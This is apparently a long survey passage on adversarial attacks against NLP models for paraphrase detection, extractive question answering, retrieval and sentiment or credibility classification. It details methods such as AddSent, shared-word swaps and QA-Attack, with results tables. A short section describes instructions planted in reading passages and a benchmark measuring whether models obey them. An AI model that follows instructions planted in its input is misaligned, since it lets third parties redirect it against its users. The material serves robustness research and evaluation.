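Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP, then trained them again with about 12,000 added PAWS-QQP pairs, which made up roughly 3% of the total. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

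| Model | QQP test, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

About 31% of PAWS-QQP pairs match, so a model that called every pair a match would score about 31%. BERT scored 33.5%, close to what we would expect if it relied on the shortcut. After training on the extra pairs, it scored 85.0% on PAWS-QQP and still scored 90.5% on ordinary questions.

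Some other models improved less than their accuracy suggests. Answering "no match" every time would score about 69%, slightly more than ESIM or DecAtt scored after the extra training. Those two did learn something, because they became better at ranking matches above non-matches, but much of their gain in accuracy could have come from answering "no match" more often.

DecAtt compares individual words across the two sentences without representing their order. Even after training on the Wikipedia set, it scored only 57.1% there, barely above the 55.8% from always answering "no match". With word representations that took account of the surrounding sentence, it scored 68.6%, compared with 90.4% for BERT.

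PAWS mainly exposed a gap in the training data of models that can represent word order, whereas models that can't represent it can't learn the task however many examples they see. People found the task easy, taking about 24 seconds per label, and individual judgements agreed with the majority at least 92% of the time. Adding the missing kind of example removed most of the drop on PAWS-QQP, so the drop is weak evidence that paraphrase detection is fragile by nature.

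Training on PAWS pairs helped less when the test pairs came from a different source. DIIN, a network that compares the two sentences word by word, scored 46.0 on the PAWS Wikipedia set after training on QQP alone. The score measures how well the model ranks matches above non-matches, and a random ranking would score about 44. Adding PAWS pairs from Quora to the training data raised the score to 70.5, while adding pairs from Wikipedia instead raised it to 92.9.

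*PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Professional translators translated 4,000 of the Wikipedia pairs into each language, apart from a few that made no sense, and a machine translated the training set. A multilingual BERT trained on all the languages scored 93.8% in English, 90.8% in French and 83.1% in Japanese. It got the same 32 test pairs wrong in every language, but some of those had wrong labels, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. In one pair labelled as a paraphrase, Thomas Wright Hill marries Sarah Lea in one sentence, and a Sarah marries "Lea Thomas Wright Hill" in the other.

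A high score on PAWS-X doesn't guarantee good paraphrase detection elsewhere. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on the English Wikipedia pairs alone. The model was wrong on only 15.2% of PAWS-X, but it mistook 32.4% of the non-paraphrase pairs they chose from the inference dataset SNLI for paraphrases. On another set of non-paraphrases, which people had rated no higher than 3 out of 5 for similarity, it was wrong 46.6% of the time.

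Michail and colleagues suspected that the model had seen too many difficult non-matches and too few easy ones. Replacing a quarter of the non-matches with unrelated sentences reduced the average error across their ten datasets only from 27.5% to 26.3%, and replacing three-quarters raised it to 36.8%. They could not identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues had mixed PAWS pairs with many more ordinary pairs, which may be why their BERT model's performance on QQP did not drop.

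### Breaking a match and making one

Even with better training data, paraphrase detection still has the same difficulty as the toy matching lists. One edit can break a match, but it can create one only if the two texts differ in a single important detail. The table shows this with two invented pairs.

| Starting pair | Edit | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I renew a visa in Spain?" / "How can I get my visa renewed in Spain?" | "Spain" becomes "Italy" in one question | no match |
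| The same | "Spain" becomes "Italy" in both questions | match |
| The same | "renew" becomes "extend" in the first question | probably still a match |
| "How do I renew a visa in Spain?" / "How do I replace a passport in Italy?" | "Italy" becomes "Spain" in the second question | still no match |
| The same | "visa" and "passport" both become "permit" | still no match |

An attack can therefore change a non-match in many more ways than a match. For example, it can insert the same word into both questions of a non-match, as in the last row, and the correct answer stays the same as long as another difference remains.

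Replacing a word in one question of a matching pair lowers the word overlap and pushes a model that relies on overlap towards "no match", even if the new word is a perfect synonym. Adding the same word to both questions of a non-matching pair raises the overlap and pushes the model towards "match". Changing a shared word in both questions doesn't change the overlap, so if the model's answer changes, word overlap alone can't explain it.

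### The attack on shared words

*Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification* (Shi and Huang, 2019) presents an attack that edits both sentences. In matching pairs, it replaces a shared word with the same new word in each sentence. One matching pair was "What is ultimate purpose of life?" and "What is the purpose of life, if not money?" The attack changed "purpose of life" to "measure of value" in both. BERT classified the original pair as matching with 99.4% confidence, but classified the edited pair as not matching with 85.2% confidence.

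For non-matches, the attack starts with two sentences from different pairs, so they are usually unrelated. It then replaces a word in each with the same new word, provided that the two original words are both nouns, both verbs or both adjectives. In one example, the questions were about how to recover a Gmail account and which school management software is best. The attack replaced "Gmail account" and "school management" with "credit score", and BERT labelled the resulting questions a match.

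These edits change the sentences' meaning but are meant to preserve the correct answer for the pair. At each step, the attack blanks out different pairs of words to find which pair's removal most lowers the paraphrase model's confidence in the correct answer. A masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, then suggests 25 words that fit both gaps, and the attack tries each one. The attack keeps the 25 versions that lower confidence most and continues until the paraphrase model fails or, for QQP, until the attack has taken five steps. MRPC's sentences are longer, so Shi and Huang doubled these limits.

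The table gives BERT's accuracy on 1,000 pairs from each dataset, half of which are matches. The last column gives its accuracy after further training on batches in which about 10% of the pairs had been attacked.

| Pairs | Before attack | After attack | After attack, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, matches | 89.0 | 33.4 | 53.0 |
| QQP, non-matches | 99.6 | 14.8 | 79.0 |
| MRPC, matches | 94.0 | 45.6 | 81.0 |
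| MRPC, non-matches | 100.0 | 2.0 | 93.0 |

Overall accuracy on QQP fell from 94.3% to 24.1%. It fell most on the non-matches, even though they began as unrelated sentences that BERT almost never confused. This suggests that a few shared words can outweigh an obvious difference in topic. Extra training also helped the non-matches most, as one would expect if BERT had relied on a shortcut that its earlier training data never contradicted. On QQP, accuracy on matches was much harder to restore. The extra training lowered BERT's score by 0.9 points on the full QQP test set and by 2.3 points on MRPC.

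The edits did not always preserve the label. For each dataset, Shi and Huang showed three people 100 altered pairs that had fooled BERT. On QQP, the majority gave the intended label to 70% of the matches and 88% of the non-matches, compared with 86% and 98% for unaltered pairs. If only 70% and 88% of BERT's errors on altered pairs were real, it was still wrong on about 47% of the altered matches and 75% of the altered non-matches. Some of the altered texts were also very odd, such as a question about what "global interactions" a visitor should bring when invited to "someone's plane in existence".

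Sentiment classification uses only one text, so this attack has no direct counterpart there. The attack's results show a serious weakness in paraphrase models, but they can't show that paraphrase detection is more fragile than sentiment classification.

### Matches with few words in common

A model that treats shared words as evidence of a match should also miss paraphrases that share few words. To collect such pairs, Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, paid people to reword a sentence as differently as possible without changing its meaning. The payment in dollars was

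reward = m / (1 + e^(5b))²

Here m is 1 if a language model judged that each sentence implied the other, and 0 otherwise. The score b, from an automatic measure called BLEURT, is higher for more similar sentences. A rewording earned 25 cents if b was 0 and 99 cents if b was −1. Participants made 5,007 attempts, 53% of which met both requirements.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on paraphrases from Twitter and measured how well its answers correlated with the correct ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.36 on MRPC and 0.22 on the new pairs. Adding 3,746 of the human-written pairs to its training data raised the second score to 0.44, and also adding machine-written pairs raised it to 0.53. More varied training data helped here too, but the model was still far from reliable. The labels came from a model that marked "Fracture a leg!" as a paraphrase of "Break a leg!",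 so some of the remaining errors may be in the labels.

### Llama 3 and later results

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 models for the same weakness by comparing their scores on PAWS and QQP. It found no sign that the kind of difficulty built into PAWS hurt the models at 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters, either before or after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The same models scored substantially lower on adversarial tests of question answering and mathematics than on ordinary ones, so paraphrase detection was the robust task in this comparison. But equal scores on PAWS and QQP show only that PAWS was no harder for these models, which could still have been poor at both.

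Michail and colleagues got much worse results than Meta when they tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compressed to use less memory. When they asked whether two sentences were "paraphrases", the model was wrong on 44.7% of PAWS-X, about the same as always answering "no". Asking whether the sentences were "expressing the same content" reduced the error to 38.1%, and the best prompt with four worked examples reduced it to 33.2%. Compression, the choice of prompt and the use of seven languages could all have contributed to the difference.

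At least some of the errors were of a familiar kind, in which the model matched sentences with different meanings. With the "paraphrases" prompt, it called 79% of the English PAWS training pairs matches, when only 44% were. It also missed some simple rewordings under every zero-shot prompt, including "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl".

Some of the other errors occur because datasets differ on what counts as a paraphrase, so a model can fail one test by applying the standard of another. Asking whether sentences were "semantically equivalent" instead of "paraphrases" reduced the error on PAWS-X from 44.7% to 40.7%, but raised it on MRPC from 23.6% to 45.9%. MRPC's judges had accepted pairs that differed in minor details, while in PAWS a swapped name or date makes a pair a non-match.

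Small models still did poorly at paraphrase detection in 2025. In *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices*, Couto Seller, Sanz Torres and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 24 billion parameters without worked examples. The best scored about 68 to 71% on the Spanish, Catalan and Galician versions of PAWS, while the multilingual BERT that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned in 2019 scored 90.7% in Spanish. The newer models' general ability did not make up for their lack of task-specific training, at least at this size.

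Word overlap more strongly influences embedding models, which turn each text into a vector separately so that software can compare millions of texts quickly. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 of these models. The researchers converted a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one element, and generated a new sentence from the changed graph. A model failed if it placed the new sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase.

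| Change to the sentence | Share of cases in which models failed |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| A negation added | 29.2% |
| Two elements swapped, such as biter and bitten | 20.8% |
| A detail removed | 10.3% |
| A word replaced by a more general one | 8.7% |

Results also depended on how the true paraphrase was worded. A model called LaBSE scored 0.97 out of 1 on PAWS paraphrases, which share most of their words with the original, but only 0.54 on ChatGPT's paraphrases, which share far fewer. The best model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.80. High scores on PAWS are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize paraphrases in fresh wording.

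Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated wording from meaning by writing four variants of each instruction. Two agreed with the instruction and two contradicted it, and each pair had one variant in similar words and one in different words. PAWS can't support this comparison because it lacks paraphrases that share few words. *MahaParaphrase* (2025), a dataset in the Indian language Marathi, includes them and sorts both paraphrases and non-paraphrases into five bands of word overlap, from 0–20% to 80–100%.

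Contradictions in ordinary writing tend to be worded much like the original, while agreements tend to be worded differently. When Frias compared only pairs of this kind, the models in most tests ranked every contradiction as more similar to the original than every agreement. With word overlap held equal, the nine model configurations ranged from slightly worse than chance to fairly good at ranking agreements above contradictions. The best two did so in 79 to 90% of comparisons where both variants were worded much like the original. These figures are rough because the test used only ten pairs of each kind per task.

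Frias also tested a filter already in use that was meant to flag instructions whose meaning had changed. It missed all 56 altered instructions, including one in which "withhold the study drug" had become "administer the study drug". A better embedding model did not fix the problem, because the filter applied the same similarity cut-off to every pair of texts, and the best cut-off depended on how many words the two texts shared.

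## Why question answering follows misleading sentences

Shared words also mislead question-answering models. An extractive model can take its answer from a sentence that repeats the words of the question, even when that sentence is about a different person, place or year.

### Choosing one span among thousands

An extractive model has to find the part of the passage that the question is about, prefer the right answer to other phrases of the same type, and decide where the answer starts and ends. Tran and Kretchmar (2024) explain in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* how models built on BERT do this with two numbers for each word. One is a score for being the first word of the answer, and the other is a score for being the last. The model returns the span with the highest total:

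score of the span from word i to word j = start score of i + end score of j, where j does not come before i

Suppose the correct answer is "Prague", with a start score of 6 and an end score of 4, for a total of 10. Rewording the question or the evidence could weaken the match between them and lower this total. An added sentence could leave the total unchanged but introduce a competing answer. If the sentence mentions "Chicago", with scores of 7 and 5, the model answers "Chicago". If "Chicago" instead scores 3 and 6, the highest total combines the start score of "Prague" with the end score of "Chicago", so the model returns all the text from "Prague" to "Chicago".

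Exact match gives credit only for the correct span, while F1 also gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the prediction + words in the correct answer)

If the correct answer is "Second law of thermodynamics" and the model returns "Second law", the exact-match score is 0 but F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. A 30-word span that begins with the correct answer, "Prague", has an F1 of 2/31, or 0.06. A fall in F1 can therefore come from wrong answers or from right answers with the wrong boundaries. If boundaries were the main problem, exact match would usually fall much further than F1.

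### How AddSent builds a misleading sentence

AddSent, the method Jia and Liang used to invent the quarterback, starts from the question. In another of their examples, the passage says that in January 1880 two of Nikola Tesla's uncles raised enough money for him to leave Gospić for Prague. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?"

1. AddSent alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with nearby words from a table of word vectors. "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and 1880 becomes 1881. If no word changes, AddSent gives up and leaves the passage alone.
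2. It invents an answer of the right type. Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer and chose a false answer for each by hand, such as "Jeff Dean" for a person. Here the false answer is "Chicago".
3. It combines the altered question and the false answer into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules. The result is often clumsy.
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent then appends an approved version to the passage: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

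In some ways, the new sentence resembles the question more closely than the real evidence does. It contains the words "moved" and "city", while the passage never directly states that Tesla moved to a city. Only the name and the year show that the sentence is irrelevant.

When several versions pass the checks, AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random without first testing any of them on the model. AddOneSent better measures how a model handles a single misleading sentence, because it tests the model on only one version.

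### Sixteen models and human readers

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models, all predating BERT, on 1,000 SQuAD questions. The table gives F1 for five of the models, the average for all 16, and human scores on the same kinds of question.

| Reader | Original passage | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, several models combined | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BiDAF, several models combined | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
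| Mnemonic Reader, single model | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Match-LSTM, single model | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Average of all 16 models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

On average, the models lost 52% of their score under AddSent and 38% under AddOneSent. People lost 13.1 points under AddSent and 3.4 points under AddOneSent. AddSent used the worst result from up to five versions of each passage, so an occasional mistake on any version lowered the score. This accounted for much of the human loss under AddSent.

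Under AddSent, which adds a sentence containing a rival answer, the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely chose words from the added sentence in 96.6% of their errors. People did so in only 27.3% of theirs.

Few of these errors came from edits that changed the correct answer. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the combined BiDAF model's failures and found only one in which the added sentence contradicted the original answer, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". The word swaps that AdvGLUE's annotators reviewed changed the correct label far more often.

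Word overlap helps explain which questions failed. Of the questions that the combined BiDAF model still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. AddSent has to change at least one word of the question, which removes a larger share of the overlap when the question is short. The model also did better when the original passage contained an exact phrase from the question, which strengthened the match with the real evidence.

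A second attack, AddAny, did not require the added text to make sense. It searched common words and the question's own words for the ten-word string that would lower a model's score the most. The average F1 of four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When the search could use only common words, the average fell to 46.1, so the question's words accounted for much of the drop. The strings were also closely fitted to the model under attack. The single BiDAF model scored 4.8 on strings made against it, but 57.1 on strings made against Match-LSTM.

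### Why a review is harder to add to

Where Tadakatsu moved has no bearing on where Tesla moved, but a sentence added to a review, as in the T3 attack, can be evidence of the reviewer's verdict. A fairer sentiment equivalent of AddSent would add a strong opinion about something else. For example, "The film my brother saw next door was dreadful" could follow a favourable review without changing its verdict. The reader would have to notice what the opinion was about, much as AddSent requires a reader to notice the name and the year. AddSent was not paired with a sentiment test like this, so its results show a weakness in question answering but don't show whether sentiment analysis is less vulnerable.

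### Altering the question

An attacker can also leave the passage alone and change the question so that the two no longer match. Welbl and colleagues did this by replacing names with other names of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech. In "Who patronized the monks in Italy?", for example, "Italy" could become "Las Vegas", or "patronized" could become "betrayed". The attack tried up to 256 random replacements at each step, kept the five most promising questions, and repeated the process up to six times. It stopped once BERT gave its original answer with more confidence than before.

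In the Fort Caroline example, this search ended with "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?" BERT still answered "San Mateo".

Swapping names succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer, and swapping other words succeeded on up to 95%. But some of the new questions were nonsense or still had the same answer. Welbl and colleagues inspected successful attacks and judged 84% of the name swaps valid, but only 51% of the other swaps. Correcting for this brings both success rates to a little under half. Name swaps succeeded less often against RoBERTa, at 34.5% before correction.

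AddSent adds a sentence to the passage, while this attack changes the question, but both expose a similar weakness. The model returns an answer even though the name next to it doesn't match the name in the question. Jia and Liang call this overstability, and Welbl and colleagues call it undersensitivity.

A training experiment suggests how models might learn to overlook such details. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on passages with only one phrase of the type the question asked for, such as a single number for a "how many" question. A model can answer these questions by picking the only number, without reading the rest of the question. On passages with several numbers, this BERT model had an F1 of 48.0. A control model, trained and tested on the same mixture of passages, scored 80.5. Adding altered questions labeled "no answer" to the first model's training raised its score to 58.9.

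The same kind of training made BERT more robust to name swaps on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 data, reducing their success rate from 54.7% to 18.9%. Overall F1 stayed at 76.5, but it fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on questions with an answer and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on those without one. The training also raised BERT's F1 on AddSent from 66.0 to 70.3, although it had included no added sentences. This modestly supports the idea that the two attacks exploit a common weakness.

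*Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2021) tested 12 configurations of extractive models on passages with small edits that changed the passages' meaning. The models consistently struggled to process these edits correctly.

### Rewording the question

If question answering systems were fragile to any change of wording, they should also do much worse when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning. *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (Gan and Ng, 2019) separated ordinary rewordings from misleading ones. For the ordinary set, a neural network suggested small changes to SQuAD questions, and two people had to agree that the meaning was unchanged, which left 1,062 questions.

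For the misleading set, the researchers rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words from near a wrong answer in the passage. One passage says that episodes of *Doctor Who* "have been televised since 1963" and that filming in high definition began with a special in 2009. The model correctly answered "2009" when asked in what year the programme began to be shown in HDTV. When the researchers changed the question to "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" but left the passage unchanged, it answered "1963".

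| Model | F1 with ordinary rewording | F1 with misleading rewording |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 to 87.6 | 89.3 to 63.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 to 74.3 | 81.0 to 48.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 to 73.5 | 81.6 to 38.3 |

Ordinary rewording lowered the models' scores by only 2 to 3 points. Misleading rewording lowered BERT's F1 by 26 points and its exact match by 25, so BERT was mostly choosing the wrong answer, not misjudging where the right one started or ended. The misleading set is small and was written to exploit this weakness, but the gap between the two sets is large for all three models. On *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese question-answering dataset, models' scores also fell less on reworded questions than on passages with misleading sentences that resembled the question.

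This means the drop in question answering depends heavily on whether an edit strengthens a rival answer, which random edits seldom do. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, applied random typos and word changes to several tasks. Replacing words with synonyms lowered BERT's score by 20.1 points on question answering and 24.7 on sentiment, and inserting a letter lowered it by 8.9 and 15.1. Their question-answering task was to select a sentence instead of a span, so the model did not have to find the exact boundaries of an answer.

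### Replacing words in the passage

QA-Attack, a word-level attack published in 2025, appears to be far more destructive. In *Deceiving question-answering models*, Li, Ni and colleagues adapted the idea behind TextFooler to passages. The attack scores each word by combining how much deleting it lowers the model's confidence in its answer with how much attention the word receives from a separate question-answering model.

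QA-Attack then takes the five highest-scoring words, asks BERT for two replacements for each, and keeps the altered passage that most changes the answer.

Under attack, T5's F1 on SQuAD fell from 88.9 to 4.7, and BERT's fell from 88.5 to 6.4. A version of TextFooler that altered only the passage reduced them to 10.6 and 23.0. The attack also worked on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, where T5 fell from 85.2 to 8.6. Using a larger model helped little. Across four sizes of BERT, F1 under attack rose from 5.7 for the smallest to 7.2 for the largest.

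The attack may often have changed the correct answer, which would weaken these scores as evidence of fragility. BERT suggests words that fit the context, but they need not be synonyms. In one example from the preprint *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024), the question is who ruled the Duchy of Normandy. The attack changed "Richard I of Normandy" to "William I of Normandy" in the passage, and the model answered with the new name. That answer is reasonable given the altered passage, but the scoring counts it as a success for the attack.

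Another example looks like a real failure. The question is whether the film *The Strangers* drew on a true story. The attack changed "inspired by real-life events" to "influenced by real-life incidents". The new wording still supports "yes", but the model switched to "no".

Li and colleagues used only automatic measures of quality, so nobody knows how common each kind of example is. They point out that changing nouns can alter the core meaning of a passage, and nouns made up 34% of the words that QA-Attack replaced on SQuAD. They also note that replacing "always" with "sometimes" can reverse the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. AddSent's sentences had to pass a human check and QA-Attack's changes did not, so the near-zero F1 can't be compared with AddSent's effect.

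### Training models to reject rivals

A model trained on misleading sentences as a defence may learn to recognise the attack instead of reading more carefully. Jia and Liang added uncorrected AddSent sentences to BiDAF's training data, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the set of false answers and put the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the original false answers, such as Jeff Dean.

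Tran and Kretchmar looked for the cause in the structure of the training data. SQuAD gives each question one answer, and SQuAD 2.0 adds questions with none. People wrote those extra questions to resemble answerable ones, so when a sentence closely matches the question but conflicts with it on one detail, the passage often has no answer. AddOneSent adds a sentence of this kind, so models trained on SQuAD 2.0 tend to return no answer, even though the real evidence is still in the passage. Older models tended to choose the false answer instead, which lowers the score just as much.

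The new training method changes the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. The usual function treats "no answer" as a span at a special marker before the question, whereas the new one trains the model to give every span a low score when there is no answer. The method also adds a second, artificial answer to about 20% of the answerable questions, so the model can no longer rely on a passage containing at most one answer.

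Besides AddOneSent, the researchers used a negation attack. If a question asks about the body of water to the east, the attack adds a sentence about a body of water "to the not east". The table gives average F1 for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on answerable questions.

| Training | Original passage | AddOneSent | Negation | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 | 40.7 |
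| New loss function only | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 | 41.3 |
| New loss function and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 13.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the second answers, since the new loss function alone left the drop as large as before. The drop shrank partly because the starting score was lower, but the scores under attack also rose, by 13 points on AddOneSent and 32 on the negation attack. As with PAWS, changing the training data removed much of a weakness that might have seemed inherent in the task. But both attacks add a single sentence in a similar form, so these results don't rule out the kind of narrow learning that Jia and Liang found.

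### Distracting passages and newer models

Making models larger did not by itself remove the problem. In 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compared scores on ordinary SQuAD with scores on Jia and Liang's adversarial version and on a set from Dynabench, a platform where people write questions to defeat existing models. The adversarial scores were substantially lower. Some of the gap may reflect harder questions, since only Jia and Liang's set keeps the original question and adds a distracting sentence.

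Recent work mostly studies retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model several passages to answer from. Misleading text can reach the model without an attacker, because a search for the question's words also finds passages that contain those words but not the answer. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) started with sets of documents that contained the answer and altered one document in each. Accuracy fell clearly when that document conflicted with the answer, imitated the evidence or left the question unanswerable. The paper attributes this to reliance on word overlap and on facts the model learned in training.

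*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested whether models could pick out the useful documents before answering. The models could easily set aside passages that belonged to other questions, but had more difficulty with passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer.

Extra reasoning does not reliably help. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a study of reasoning models, grouped distractions by their similarity to the question. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Longer distractions did not lead to longer reasoning, which suggests that the models were treating similar text as useful information for their answers.

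The amount of distracting text also matters. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) mixed hard distractions, which are related to the question but don't contain the answer, with easier ones. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on questions people typed into Google. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Share of distractions that are hard | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
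|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| 5% | 90.0 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| 20% | 91.0 | 79.5 | 70.5 |
| 80% | 84.0 | 71.5 | 62.5 |

Length alone did little harm, as the top row shows. In the longest inputs, of 128,000 tokens, filling the first 5% with hard distractions caused almost half of the total loss, but that 5% is more text than the whole of the shortest input. With about 3,200 tokens of hard distractions, accuracy fell by 5 points in inputs of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens and by 8 points in inputs of 32,000, even though the distractions' share of the input ranged from 80% in the shortest of these to 5% in the longest. For this model, the quantity of hard text seems to matter more than its share.

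Irrelevant text can distract a model even from answers it could give from memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, says that scores on factual questions fell by 30 to 40% when the questions came with documents that lacked the answer. After the developers trained the model on questions with irrelevant documents, the loss was only 10%. The model could have ignored the documents entirely, so it was not just struggling to choose between two spans.

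None of these tests repeats AddSent on current models, and their scores can't be compared with the average of 36.4 from 2017. But they show that text resembling the question is still a problem for several newer models, and that suitable training can greatly reduce the problem.

### False evidence and planted instructions

A passage can also mislead a model by containing an instruction. For example, a web page might include the line "Reply only in French", which is irrelevant to the user's question. A model that obeys this line is treating part of the reading material as a command. AddSent causes a different error, because the model still follows the user's instruction to answer the question but uses the wrong evidence.

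*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) measures the first kind of error with DistractionIF, a benchmark whose reference passages contain text that looks like instructions. Larger models were consistently worse at ignoring this text, and further training recovered only part of the lost performance. A model might learn to reject the sentence about Tadakatsu and still follow the line about French, so question-answering tests need to score the two errors separately.

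## When sentiment and topic classifiers hold and when they fail

A passage in SQuAD usually answers a question in one place, so one misleading sentence can outweigh the evidence. By contrast, a long review or news story contains many cues to the same label, and losing one seldom matters. This redundancy is the main reason to expect sentiment and topic classifiers to be robust, and it may help explain why the best models lost at most 2.1 points on the IMDB challenge sets. But redundancy protects a classifier much better against random edits than against an attacker who searches for the words that influence it most.

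### How many cues an attack has to hide

A simple classifier might count the favourable and unfavourable words in a review and return whichever label has more. If a 200-word review has nine favourable words and three unfavourable ones, an attacker has to hide seven favourable words to make the label negative, which leaves two against three. In a 20-word review with three favourable words and one unfavourable word, the attacker has to hide only the three favourable words.

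| Review | Edits needed | Share of words | Chance that as many random edits would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, three cues against one | 3 | 15% | 1 in 1,140 |
| 200 words, nine cues against three | 7 | 3.5% | about 1 in 60 billion |

Random edits are far less likely to change the classifier's label for the longer review, but a targeted attack can flip that label by changing a smaller share of the words. The share is smaller mainly because opinions make up less of the longer review, as they would if most of it described the plot. An attacker can also replace an opinion word with a synonym. If "terrific" replaces "superb", a reader still sees praise, but the classifier may not give the new word the same weight.

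### Redundancy in news articles

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, attacked classifiers that detect four kinds of unreliable content: articles from hyperpartisan outlets, sentences that use propaganda techniques, Twitter threads that spread rumours, and claims refuted by sentences from Wikipedia. They also read 20 altered texts from each of the four tasks to see whether the original label still applied. They chose texts that an automatic score rated as the best attacks, so these are not typical examples.

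Single edits seldom altered the message of the news articles. The attack only swapped in synonyms in six of the 20 articles, and it changed the meaning of just a few unimportant sentences in another 13. In one of those 13, it replaced "east Aleppo" with "south Aleppo", but the article had another 347 words about the same events. Only one article changed enough to put its label in doubt. The meaning of short factual claims was easier to change. Changing one digit in the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American 1986 film made a true claim false, and five of the 20 fact-checking edits changed the meaning this much.

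| Task | Text | Decisions changed by BERT-ATTACK | Queries per text | Large changes of meaning, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | whole article | 90% | 910 | 1 |
| Rumour detection | thread of posts | 62% | 860 | 8 |
| Fact checking | claim and evidence | 83% | 153 | 5 |
| Propaganda | one sentence | 72% | 76 | 0 |

The classifiers nevertheless failed most often on the news articles. The rates are averages over four classifiers and count any changed decision, even from wrong to right. Because the articles were redundant, the attack could change many words without losing the message or changing the correct label. The news task was also hard before any attack, with F1 scores of only 71 to 78 across the four classifiers, while the three largest scored 94 to 97 on fact checking. Small changes may therefore have been enough to flip the decision on many articles.

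### Length without a change of task

The news articles and the rumour threads were both long and both took hundreds of queries to attack, but attacks succeeded far less often on the threads. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post gives some hint of the rumour's credibility, so an attacker has to alter many of them. The language of Twitter may also have hampered attacks built on models of well-formed text. Despite their length, though, the threads did not repeat their subject as the articles did. Replies tended to drift from it, so changing a word or two in the first post could change what the whole thread was about.

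Comparing long and short texts within one task gives a cleaner test. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve attacks on sentiment classifiers for full IMDB reviews and single sentences from SST-2. The table gives the success rates for six of the attacks, averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

| Attack | IMDB, whole reviews | SST-2, single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 94% |
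| BAE | 36% | 68% |
| PSO | 27% | 72% |
| DeepWordBug | 74% | 79% |
| TextBugger, OpenAttack version | 79% | 65% |
| VIPER | 88% | 63% |

Nine of the twelve attacks succeeded more often on the short texts. The three exceptions all came from OpenAttack, a software library whose versions of the attacks changed more words than the others. Part of the longer texts' protection may have come from the researchers' limit of 500 queries per text, because attacks on longer texts need more queries. In the original tests of TextFooler, Jin and colleagues set no such limit, and the attack used an average of 1,134 queries on each IMDB review against BERT, compared with 166 on each short film review.

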